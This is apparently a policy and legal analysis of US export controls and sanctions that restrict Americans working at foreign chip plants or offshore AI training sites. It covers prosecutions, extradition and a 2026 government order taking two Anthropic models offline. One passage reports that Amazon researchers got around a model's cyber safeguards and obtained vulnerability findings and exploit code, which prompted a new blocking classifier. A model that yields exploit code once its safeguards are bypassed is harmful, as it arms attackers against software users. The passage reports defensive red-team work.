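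Other Americans changed roles. Whitten, Maberry and colleagues (2022), in *China Semiconductor Regulations, Episode II*, advised that Americans at Chinese chipmakers could still contribute to their companies while keeping their citizenship and complying with the law. At Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking machines, for example, US citizens Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei gave up their positions as core technical staff (Shen, *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*). Both stayed at the company, which did not describe their new jobs (Tom's Hardware, *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*). Two American directors also left AMEC's board for "personal reasons" (Zhang, *Tech war*).

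A change of title does not show how much help the company lost, because a former head of engineering can still answer a colleague's question over lunch. US officials would find that conversation much harder to detect than a signature on a delivery form.

### An exemption for American and allied employers

BIS later narrowed the ban. By April 2024, section 744.6 exempted individual Americans from the chip notice if they worked for a company based in the United States or in one of two groups of partner countries. The exemption does not apply if the employer's majority owner is a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

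The exemption depends on whom the person is working for at the time. In the regulation's example, a freelancer may take a job for a company based in an allied country but needs a licence to do the same work for a company based elsewhere. An American engineer at ASML could therefore service a machine at a Chinese plant without a licence under this notice, while one employed by SMIC could not. The exemption does not apply to the employers themselves, so an American toolmaker still needs a licence for work that the notice covers.

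BIS presumably reasoned that an allied toolmaker could replace its American engineers with Dutch or Japanese ones, so barring only the Americans would take away their assignments without depriving the Chinese plant of much. To deny the plant that help, the United States needs allied governments to restrict their own companies. In its December 2024 chip controls, BIS offered exemptions to partner countries that adopted equivalent rules. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that BIS did so partly because it cannot impose on foreigners the kind of rule it imposes on US persons.

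A Gulf order with this exemption would cause much the same problem as the Russia bans' exception for American-owned entities. Americans employed by OpenAI or Oracle would be free from personal liability, while those employed by the Emirati operator might have to stop work, depending on how BIS classified the UAE.

### Giving up citizenship

US citizens cannot escape a ban by moving abroad, but they can renounce their citizenship. The best-known person in the chip industry to do so is Gerald Yin (Yin Zhiyao), AMEC's founder and chairman. Yin was born in Beijing, earned a doctorate in California and worked at American chip companies for two decades before founding AMEC in 2004.

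AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed Yin as a US citizen. Its report for 2024, published in April 2025, listed him as Chinese (Zhang, *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship Amid Intensifying Tech Tensions with Washington*, 2025). A stock exchange filing of January 8, 2026 confirmed the change and showed that Yin, then 82, planned to sell a 0.046 percent stake in AMEC to pay taxes connected with regaining Chinese nationality (Caixin, *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai*, 2026).

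The filing explains why Yin was selling shares but not why he changed nationality. The 2022 rule is an obvious possible reason, and Caixin links the two, but age, family or tax planning could also have contributed. Yin also remained in charge of AMEC as a US citizen for some time after the rule took effect.

Renouncing US citizenship would be too slow to help most engineers at the Gulf site. A citizen normally has to appear before a US consular officer abroad, and renouncing does not excuse earlier violations. Someone without a second nationality would become stateless. Renouncing may still be reasonable for a founder who has a large shareholding and a Chinese passport to return to, and who wants to keep running the company. A long-lasting ban could therefore fail to restrain some of the most committed and senior people it targets.

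### What happened to the plants

In late 2022 many observers expected the plants to stall. An investor told Caixin that SMIC, YMTC and CXMT might get stuck at their existing technology. The research firm TrendForce warned in *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) that YMTC's efforts to catch up might fizzle. *The US Talents Sanctions* (2022), from the Singapore research school RSIS, said the rule might "cripple" the industry in the short run. An industry executive told The China Project that a company like YMTC could operate for at most three months without software and other updates from its toolmakers.

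YMTC lasted far longer than three months and went on to sell the 232-layer memory that Caixin's sources had expected it to struggle with. By 2025, CXMT was selling DDR5, a newer generation of working memory. In 2023, the phone maker Huawei released a flagship chip made with SMIC's 7-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, took this as evidence that the 2022 controls were too weak to stop such progress.

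But SMIC had reportedly developed an earlier 7-nanometre process before the rule took effect. Americans may have contributed to that work, and their knowledge would have remained in the plant's procedures and with their colleagues after they left. The Huawei chip also does not show how much each unit cost to make or how many had to be thrown away.

The plants had several ways to replace what they lost. A week after the rule, YMTC was still recruiting graduates and offering them homes at 40 percent below the market price, Yole Group reported. New graduates could not immediately replace an engineer with twenty years' experience, but they could learn from colleagues who stayed. Chinese equipment makers also grew quickly. According to Caixin, AMEC's revenue rose by 43.9 percent in the first half of 2025, and by June it had delivered more than 6,800 machines to over 150 production lines worldwide.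 Yin had said in 2024 that China was basically self-sufficient in equipment supply, though the quality still lagged behind that of foreign equipment.

### People or equipment?

It is hard to tell how much of the disruption came from losing people, because BIS restricted equipment and people in the same rule and at the same time put YMTC on its "unverified list", which makes American exports harder. Bloomberg could not establish which restriction had caused the toolmakers to withdraw their staff from YMTC. Lam also suspended deliveries of parts in the same week its engineers left.

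Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled parts, but a plant cannot stockpile visits from engineers. The China Project thought the restriction on people was probably the most important part of the package because it threatened existing production lines, whereas a ban on new equipment mainly threatened expansion.

Later evidence points weakly the other way. SemiAnalysis noted that Chinese companies kept importing billions of dollars of advanced chipmaking equipment after the rule. In early 2025 China still accounted for a significant part of American toolmakers' revenue, and KLA's sales there were largely holding up because Chinese plants had no domestic alternative to its measuring tools, according to Fortune (2025). Many of those sales were of equipment for making older kinds of chips that the rule did not cover. The plants also never completely lost either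 foreign equipment or foreign help, so their survival does not show that they could have managed without both.

An outside researcher would need a plant that lost its American employees but kept its suppliers, and another that lost its suppliers but kept its employees. AMEC comes closest to the first. Soon after the rule, it said its business was "operating as normal" (Cao, *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*), and it later grew quickly even as some of its Americans gave up important roles. But AMEC had an interest in reassuring investors, its founder stayed, and restrictions on its foreign competitors probably helped its sales.

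The evidence that the rule worked quickly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did lasting damage. A threat to individuals made several companies withdraw staff within days, before BIS could plausibly have prosecuted anyone. It did not stop the Chinese industry in the following years. The quick withdrawal matters more for the Gulf case, because a training run takes weeks or months, and a president might be satisfied with a delay that a chipmaker could survive. Whether an AI site could replace its Americans in that time depends on the site.

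### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied its rules on support directly to AI. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It listed three activities that might require a licence. Two involve supplying or transferring chips. The third is a US person providing support, or performing "any contract, service, or employment", knowing that the work "will be used for or may assist the training of AI models" for a company based in one of those countries or in Macau.

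An earlier sentence in the statement limits how that wording applies to all three activities. A licence may be necessary when there is "knowledge" that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. The statement therefore does not forbid Americans to train a Chinese company's shopping assistant. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reads it the same way and notes that the restrictions cover US persons as well as chip exports.

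At the Gulf site, the cluster's customer would matter more than the building's owner. If a Chinese laboratory rented the cluster to train a model for military intelligence, an American engineer who knew this would probably need a licence, even if an Emirati company paid the salary. Working for an American employer would not remove that requirement, because the exemption for American and allied companies applies only to the chip notice. An engineer who deliberately avoided finding out would also be at risk, since BIS warns exporters against "self-blinding". The statement would not apply if the developer came from San Francisco or Abu Dhabi and had no military-intelligence customer.

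BIS also warned foreign companies that it could put them on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. It could do so if they trained models that could support such uses for Chinese customers, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". (The EAR are BIS's export regulations.) An Emirati operator could therefore lose its supply of chips even if every American on its staff had obeyed the law.

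BIS could try to go further by issuing an "is informed" notice about a particular data centre, so that Americans there would need a licence whatever they knew about the model's purpose. It would have to argue that work at the site could support one of the uses listed in section 744.6. It made a similar argument about memory chips in 2022, and a frontier model that could help design weapons might be an easier case. The argument would be weaker if the president's concern was the developer losing control of the model, since that is not on the list. An IEEPA order would not need a link to weapons or military intelligence.

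## Americans charged for work they did abroad

American engineers left Chinese chip plants within days of the 2022 rule, before BIS had punished anyone for staying. Prosecutors have charged Americans for work they did abroad, and at least one has gone to prison. But in the best-known IEEPA cases, the work benefited a sanctioned person, company or country, and the Gulf case may not involve one.

### A talk in Pyongyang

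Virgil Griffith, a US citizen, lived in Singapore and worked as a senior researcher for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2018 he wanted to set up an Ethereum computer in North Korea. He texted a colleague that it would "help them circumvent the current sanctions on them", according to a court opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

The State Department refused him permission to travel to North Korea, but he went anyway in April 2019 and spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced* describes how he adapted his presentations to the audience, got North Korean officials' approval for them, and answered questions from people he understood to work for the government. Afterwards he tried to recruit other Americans to provide similar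 help. He never obtained an OFAC licence.

US authorities arrested Griffith in November 2019 when he landed in Los Angeles, according to Blockworks' *Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5 Years in Prison*. He pleaded guilty in September 2021 to one count of conspiring to violate IEEPA. In April 2022 Judge Kevin Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000, according to The Block's *Ethereum dev Virgil Griffith sentenced to 63 months*.

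Castel cut the sentence to 56 months in July 2024. He cited Griffith's clean prior record and his hardships in custody, according to crypto.news' *Ethereum developer Virgil Griffith released early from prison*. Griffith moved to a halfway house in Baltimore in April 2025 and applied for a presidential pardon (BTW Media's *Griffith leaves prison, seeks pardon* (2025)).

Griffith's talk drew on publicly available information, and his lawyers argued that he was curious rather than criminal. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether IEEPA's exemption for information protected any of the talk. An American who gave a public lecture on training methods would be in a better position than Griffith, who tailored his advice to one government's needs. Debugging a particular customer's training run is closer to what he did.

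Government lawyers have since described a ban on services more narrowly. In December 2025 they asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit by people who feared that a sanctions order would restrict their activities. The *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the ban looked less threatening when read with the exemption for information and existing agency guidance. It also faulted the plaintiffs for not seeking authorisation from OFAC. An argument in a civil case does not bind prosecutors, but a defendant could quote it. An engineer in doubt at the Gulf site could also ask OFAC, but might not get an answer until after the training run had finished.

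### Working for sanctioned Russians

Griffith sought out a sanctioned country to help. Jack Hanick's job became illegal while he held it, and the same might happen to an engineer at the Gulf site.

Hanick, a US citizen and former Fox News director, moved to Russia in July 2013 to help the businessman Konstantin Malofeyev build a television network. OFAC sanctioned Malofeyev in December 2014 for financing separatists in Ukraine. The Justice Department's *TV Producer for Russian Oligarch Charged with Violating Crimea-Related Sanctions* alleges that Hanick kept working for him until at least 2017, with titles including board chairman, and helped with television projects in Greece and Bulgaria. Two nominally separate Russian companies paid him, and he wired some of the money to a bank account in New York.

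Hanick did much of this openly. For most of a decade, the Justice Department did not appear to consider him important enough to indict, according to Toosi (2023) in *A Whole Appeasement Psychology*. FBI agents interviewed him in February 2021, and prosecutors say he lied about Malofeyev's role in the Bulgarian project. Kharon's *Russian Monarchist TV Tycoon's Former Producer Charged in U.S. With Sanctions Violations* reported that a search of Hanick's email also turned up an unpublished memoir, which prosecutors cited in the indictment.

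British authorities arrested Hanick in London on February 3, 2022, at the request of the United States. A court unsealed his indictment the following month, charging him with violating IEEPA and making false statements. It was the first criminal indictment over the sanctions that followed Russia's 2014 intervention in Ukraine. At the time, he was free on bail in London, and no date had been set for a possible extradition (Law360's *Ex-Fox Producer Accused Of Aiding Russian Television Baron*).

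The false-statements charge does not depend on what the sanctions cover, so it could survive even if a court found the sanctions unclear, as in Banki's case.

Dimitri Simes, a naturalized US citizen from the Soviet Union, presented and produced programmes for Channel One, a Russian state broadcaster. OFAC sanctioned the broadcaster on May 8, 2022. Prosecutors allege that from about June 2022 Simes and his wife Anastasia provided it with services and received more than $1 million, a car with a driver, an allowance for a Moscow flat and a team of ten employees. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced three charges against each of them, each carrying a maximum of 20 years in prison (*Channel One Russia TV Contributor Charged with Violating U.S. Sanctions, Money Laundering*). The *Indictment* (2024) covers both the work and the money they received.

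Prosecutors believed the couple were in Russia. FBI agents had searched their Virginia home the previous month while they were away, and Simes said the agents took everything except his handgun.

In May 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges on free-speech grounds. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, thought his arguments were stronger than she had expected, according to The New York Times' *American Commentator Who Worked for Russian TV Challenges Biden-era Charges* (2026). JBM (2026), retelling the story on Substack, noted that judges might give more weight to the $1 million. An engineer who kept a cluster running would find it harder than a television presenter to claim to be a journalist.

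The Trump administration has scaled back much of its predecessor's work against foreign influence. But in late September, Taibbi (2026), in *Free Speech Discussion*, still described the Simes case as having extended across several administrations. Simes had advised Trump's first campaign, so a change of president, even to a friendly one, might not end an engineer's prosecution.

### The Americans who hacked for the UAE

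The closest parallel to the Gulf case is that of three Americans, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had worked in US intelligence or the military. Between 2016 and 2019 they were senior managers at a UAE company that hacked computers and phones for the Emirati government, according to ITPro's *DoJ fines former intel operatives who provided hacker-for-hire services to UAE*. Zetter's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* names the company as DarkMatter.

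The men belonged to Project Raven, a secret unit that helped the UAE spy on its enemies (Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*). Its tools included "zero-click" attacks, which can break into a device without its owner doing anything. Some of the targets were in the United States.

Prosecutors relied on arms-export and computer-crime law, not sanctions, which did not cover DarkMatter. Arms-export law requires a licence to give foreigners certain military and intelligence help. The three had provided cyber services to an Emirati government agency without the necessary US authorisation, according to a George Mason University summary for its researchers.

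They avoided prison through a deferred prosecution agreement in September 2021. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges but agree to drop them later if the defendants keep its terms. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1,685,000. The Justice Department called the agreement the first of its kind, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*. The three-year deferral should have ended in September 2024.

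NDTV reported that the payments equalled what the men had earned from the work. A penalty of that size gives little financial reason to quit, because someone who is never charged keeps the whole salary. The other terms probably hurt more. The men had to cooperate with the authorities, give up their security clearances for life and accept lifetime limits on the jobs they could take. An AI engineer who hoped to return to an American laboratory might fear similar limits more than a fine.

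Gericke was a former US citizen by the time of the agreement. Giving up citizenship therefore did not keep him out of the case.

The case shows that prosecutors will charge Americans who work for a friendly government. But DarkMatter's staff broke into other people's accounts, including accounts with American companies, and an ordinary training run has no comparable victims. Prosecutors charged three senior managers but not David Evenden, a former National Security Agency analyst who has described being recruited for the Emirati spying programme. If prosecutors made the same choice at the Gulf site, they would start with an American executive, even though an engineer might be harder to replace.

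### Months or years to charge

The table compares the four cases.

| Defendants | Who benefited from the work | When the charges became public | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgil Griffith | North Korea | 7 months after the talk | Left prison for a halfway house in April 2025 |
| Jack Hanick | A sanctioned Russian businessman | 7 years after the sanctions | On bail in London in March 2022 |
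| Dimitri Simes | A sanctioned Russian broadcaster | 2 years after the sanctions | Motion to dismiss filed in May 2026 |
| Baier, Adams and Gericke | The UAE government | 5 years after the work began | Agreed in 2021 to pay $1,685,000 |

Even charges brought within seven months, as in Griffith's case, would come too late to interrupt most training runs. The threat of prosecution can stop a run only if people leave because they expect to be charged. The president could ask prosecutors to charge one engineer quickly, but they would still need evidence that the engineer had wilfully violated the order.

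Much of that evidence could come from the engineer's own messages. Griffith discussed in texts how his plans would help North Korea get around sanctions, and Hanick promised in emails to carry out Malofeyev's instructions. Work on a large cluster also leaves login records and messages about failed jobs. An Emirati operator might refuse to hand over its copies, but prosecutors could seek a warrant for an account with an American email provider.

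### Arrest and extradition

Griffith lived abroad but flew home, and Hanick travelled to a country that often extradites people to the United States. Simes, who holds both Russian and American citizenship, stayed in Russia, which does not extradite its own citizens.

An engineer in Abu Dhabi would be somewhere in between. The UAE has long had no extradition treaty with the United States, but its government could still deport a wanted American as a favour. The State Department can also revoke the passport of someone wanted on a federal felony warrant, which could make it hard to keep living and working in the UAE.

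Travel elsewhere would be risky too. According to *Sweden*, a post on sanctions extraditions by the law firm Duane Morris, Bulgaria has extradited two Russians, Oleg Olshansky and Sergey Ivin, on US sanctions charges. Ivin was arrested at Sofia Airport in October 2025. But Bulgaria belongs to the European Union, which has its own sanctions on Russia, so it may be less willing to extradite someone for AI work that is legal in Europe.

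Many extradition laws require the alleged conduct to be a crime in both countries. In February 2025, the UK Supreme Court made this condition harder for the United States to meet when it blocked the extradition of a man named El-Khouri, whom US prosecutors wanted to try over an alleged insider-trading scheme. The ruling came four years after his extradition hearing. The court held that if someone physically acted outside the United States, extradition depends on whether British law would also punish equivalent acts committed outside Britain. Mondaq's *Schrödinger's criminality* calls the decision a significant setback for the Justice Department.

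If British police arrested an American engineer at Heathrow for restarting a training job in Abu Dhabi, the engineer would have a strong argument against extradition unless Britain had adopted a similar ban that applied abroad. An engineer who flew to New York would not have that argument. A president who wanted Americans to face the threat of prosecution wherever they traveled would therefore need allies to pass similar laws, which could not happen within a week.

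Defendants who stay abroad can also lose the chance to have their legal arguments heard. Natalia Bardakova, a Russian citizen, left California for her home in Russia three days after FBI agents questioned her. Prosecutors later charged her with conspiring to help the industrialist Oleg Deripaska evade sanctions. As Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Extends Fugitive Disentitlement Doctrine to Russian Who Refused to Return* explains, her lawyers argued that IEEPA exempted her conduct or did not cover what she had done abroad. The trial judge, who was also Griffith's judge, refused to consider those arguments because Bardakova was a fugitive. The appeals court also applied this doctrine, known as fugitive disentitlement, for reasons Judge Sack gave in *United States v. Bardakova*.

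An American in the Gulf could face the same choice between returning to risk a trial and staying away without a ruling on whether the ban was lawful. If accused of running away, someone who already lived in Abu Dhabi when the order came out could reply that they had stayed at home. Simes might face the same accusation, but his case is in Washington, where the Bardakova decision is not binding.

A home or family in the United States makes it harder to stay abroad. The FBI was able to search Simes's house while he was in Moscow. An engineer with a mortgage in Texas and parents in Ohio may therefore obey an order that a colleague with a second passport and no American property would ignore.

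### How many people could prosecutors charge?

TRAC, a Syracuse University centre that compiles federal enforcement data, counted ten prosecutions and twelve convictions under section 1705 from October 2025 to March 2026. Some of the convictions were presumably in cases that began earlier. At that rate, prosecutors would bring about twenty cases a year across all sanctions programmes. Many IEEPA defendants are accused of shipping goods, not of working abroad. Charging twenty Americans at the Gulf site would roughly double the annual total.

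That might not matter much if one early arrest frightened the other Americans at a site into leaving, but it would if most stayed because each could reasonably hope prosecutors would choose someone else.

OFAC can impose fines without a prosecutor. Its September 2026 settlement with the permanent resident who had advised an Iranian software company shows that individuals can face large civil penalties. But that person had co-founded the company, so the case is weak evidence of how OFAC would treat an ordinary employee.

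Prosecutors in these cases did not charge any ordinary employee of an unsanctioned foreign company with facilitation alone. Griffith's employer was not under sanctions, but he helped North Korea directly. Hanick and Simes allegedly worked for sanctioned parties, and the charges in the DarkMatter case did not involve a facilitation ban. TRAC's totals do not separate facilitation from other violations, so they cannot rule out a less prominent case of this kind.

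In the Schlumberger and Cameron cases, the authorities penalised the companies, not the managers who gave the approvals. At the Gulf site, if the operator were Emirati and had not itself broken US law, the government could punish only the Americans who stayed.

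## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two of its AI models in one evening by sending the company a letter. Prosecutors, by comparison, need months to charge someone who works abroad. The episode is the best evidence so far of how quickly an American AI developer obeys a government order, although the order differed in several ways from a ban on assisting training abroad.

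Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, which set off a 24-hour scramble, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

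### Offline the same evening

The administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic then received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

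"Foreign person" is a broader term in export controls than in most IEEPA rules because it includes foreigners in the United States who are not permanent residents. The letter therefore covered some Anthropic staff, such as engineers on work visas, who would be US persons under a typical IEEPA ban.

Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The Associated Press reported the shutdown at 10:29 p.m., in a story ABC News carried as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic may have missed the deadline, but it took at most a little over five hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called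 the order a misunderstanding and said the company was complying anyway.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

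The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says that in over 99 percent of cases, the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported.

### Two legal grounds

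The letter was an "is informed" notice, the kind BIS used in 2022 to restrict work at Chinese chip plants. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says such letters usually restrict a company's sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

The order cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, BIS's export regulations, lets the agency impose a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

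Those countries include China, Russia and Venezuela. The order covered all foreigners, so a hospital in Toronto lost access to Fable 5 under a rule about hostile countries' military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the ECRA provision, section 4817, requires before the department identifies a technology as "emerging" (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global reported. He said that "is informed" letters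 do not necessarily go through the process used for licences. His explanation may be right about section 744.22, but it does not obviously answer the question about section 4817.

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds depend on Anthropic having exported something. When a user in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, the model stays on those servers. BIS has not considered cloud computing services to be exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on and that were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived.

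To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department had to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that letting someone use a model counts as releasing it, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

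The department could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. But the deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, access to a model may not count as a release just because users could distill it.

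Five months before the letter, on January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to give BIS this power by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let BIS control a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce secretary finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*). Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, listed the bill as still before the Senate Banking Committee in August.

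The vote is awkward for the government, but a court would probably not treat it as decisive, since only one chamber has passed the bill. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, was also more cautious than Lawler. He said the laws do not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room to argue that they cover it implicitly.

The bill would do little in the Gulf case. One supporter said it would let BIS require a licence when a Chinese firm wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data centre. But it applies only to foreigners who connect remotely, so it would not restrict an American engineer logging in from San Francisco or an Emirati technician working inside the building.

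### The government's case

The government justified the order mainly by citing the danger the models posed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. An administration official told Axios that access had to stay blocked until the government hardened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Mayer Brown is sceptical of the order's breadth but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

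Anthropic disputed the danger. It says every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which Kessler had named as the part of the department that assesses models, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's testers seem to have been less alarmed than the department was in its letter.

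Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gave the government's legal position its most sympathetic reading by an outside scholar. He called the authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". In his view the answer depends on what the order controls:

- The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees.
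- Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the EAR already restricts, such as software for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to justify. The government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so that only a complete ban would do.

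Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he assessed what export law might allow rather than the two provisions the department cited. The letter weakened the argument based on the models' answers, because it restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. The department therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a much weaker one for barring every foreigner from using a chatbot.

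The distinction matters for offshore training because sending model weights from California to a data centre in Abu Dhabi is an export in a much more ordinary sense than answering a question from a user in Toronto. BIS might have a stronger legal case if it required a licence to transfer the weights.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order exceeded every statute that could authorize it, including IEEPA. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Legion told the court that losing access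 to the models was making it less viable as a business, according to Rasser.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once access returned. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). No judge ruled on that question, so the department could use the same legal theory again. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary framework for frontier models.

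### Why a doubtful letter worked

Anthropic didn't agree to the government's request, but it complied within hours of receiving the letter, even though it had serious legal objections. HSF Kramer notes that the company chose to work with the government instead of challenging the controls in court. That was probably sensible, because Anthropic's offices, bank accounts and executives are mostly within reach of US prosecutors, and a lawsuit might have taken longer than the negotiations did.

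On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners. It did so at the government's request, without a letter ordering it to. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, but Anthropic's experience must have made refusal look riskier.

A president who wanted to stop a training run at a site operated by OpenAI or Oracle might therefore get quick compliance, even with an order that lawyers considered weak. But this is a single case, and Anthropic may be unusual because it had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments and was already in a damaging dispute with the Pentagon.

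### Where the Gulf case differs

The order stopped people from using finished models but did not stop training. It required a licence only for exports and transfers to foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could keep developing both models. The company also trained its new classifier while the controls were in force. When the controls ended, Anthropic could turn the models back on. A developer that halted a training run would fall further behind its competitors each day, so it might have more reason to go to court.

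The letter also went to the company that controlled the servers' software and could switch the models off itself. If an Emirati company operates the Gulf site, the president has no equivalent company to write to. An American developer renting the site might be able to cancel its own job remotely, but an Emirati developer would not be required to cancel its job.

The June order restricted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. An order against assisting AI training abroad would restrict Americans instead. An Emirati employer already knows which of its staff hold American passports, so it could send them home and keep its other engineers at work. Anthropic might also be able to comply more selectively with another order restricting foreigners, since it has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship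 and nationality.

The order also did not test IEEPA, because the Commerce Department acted under ECRA. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that IEEPA is an even weaker basis for restricting access to a model, partly because it exempts informational materials. The essay also notes that OFAC has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

Finally, Anthropic's management decided for the whole company, with lawyers to advise it and a government willing to negotiate. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi would have to decide personally whether to stop work, perhaps while an Emirati manager offered a bonus for staying until the training run finished.

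## A hypothetical order against offshore training, tested clause by clause

Whether that engineer broke the law would depend on how the president worded the ban. No president has issued such an order, so the one below is invented. Its facilitation language comes from the Iran rules, and its compute threshold is based on the idea behind the outbound investment rule.

> **HYPOTHETICAL ORDER**
>
> **1. Emergency.** The President finds that foreign governments and companies could seize, copy or misuse powerful AI models during training abroad. This is an unusual and extraordinary threat to US national security, with its source in substantial part outside the United States.
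>
> **2. Training.** No US person, wherever located, may train an AI model at a listed site if the model's developer has used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. The Treasury may list a foreign site if a foreign person owns the land, building or computers there.
>
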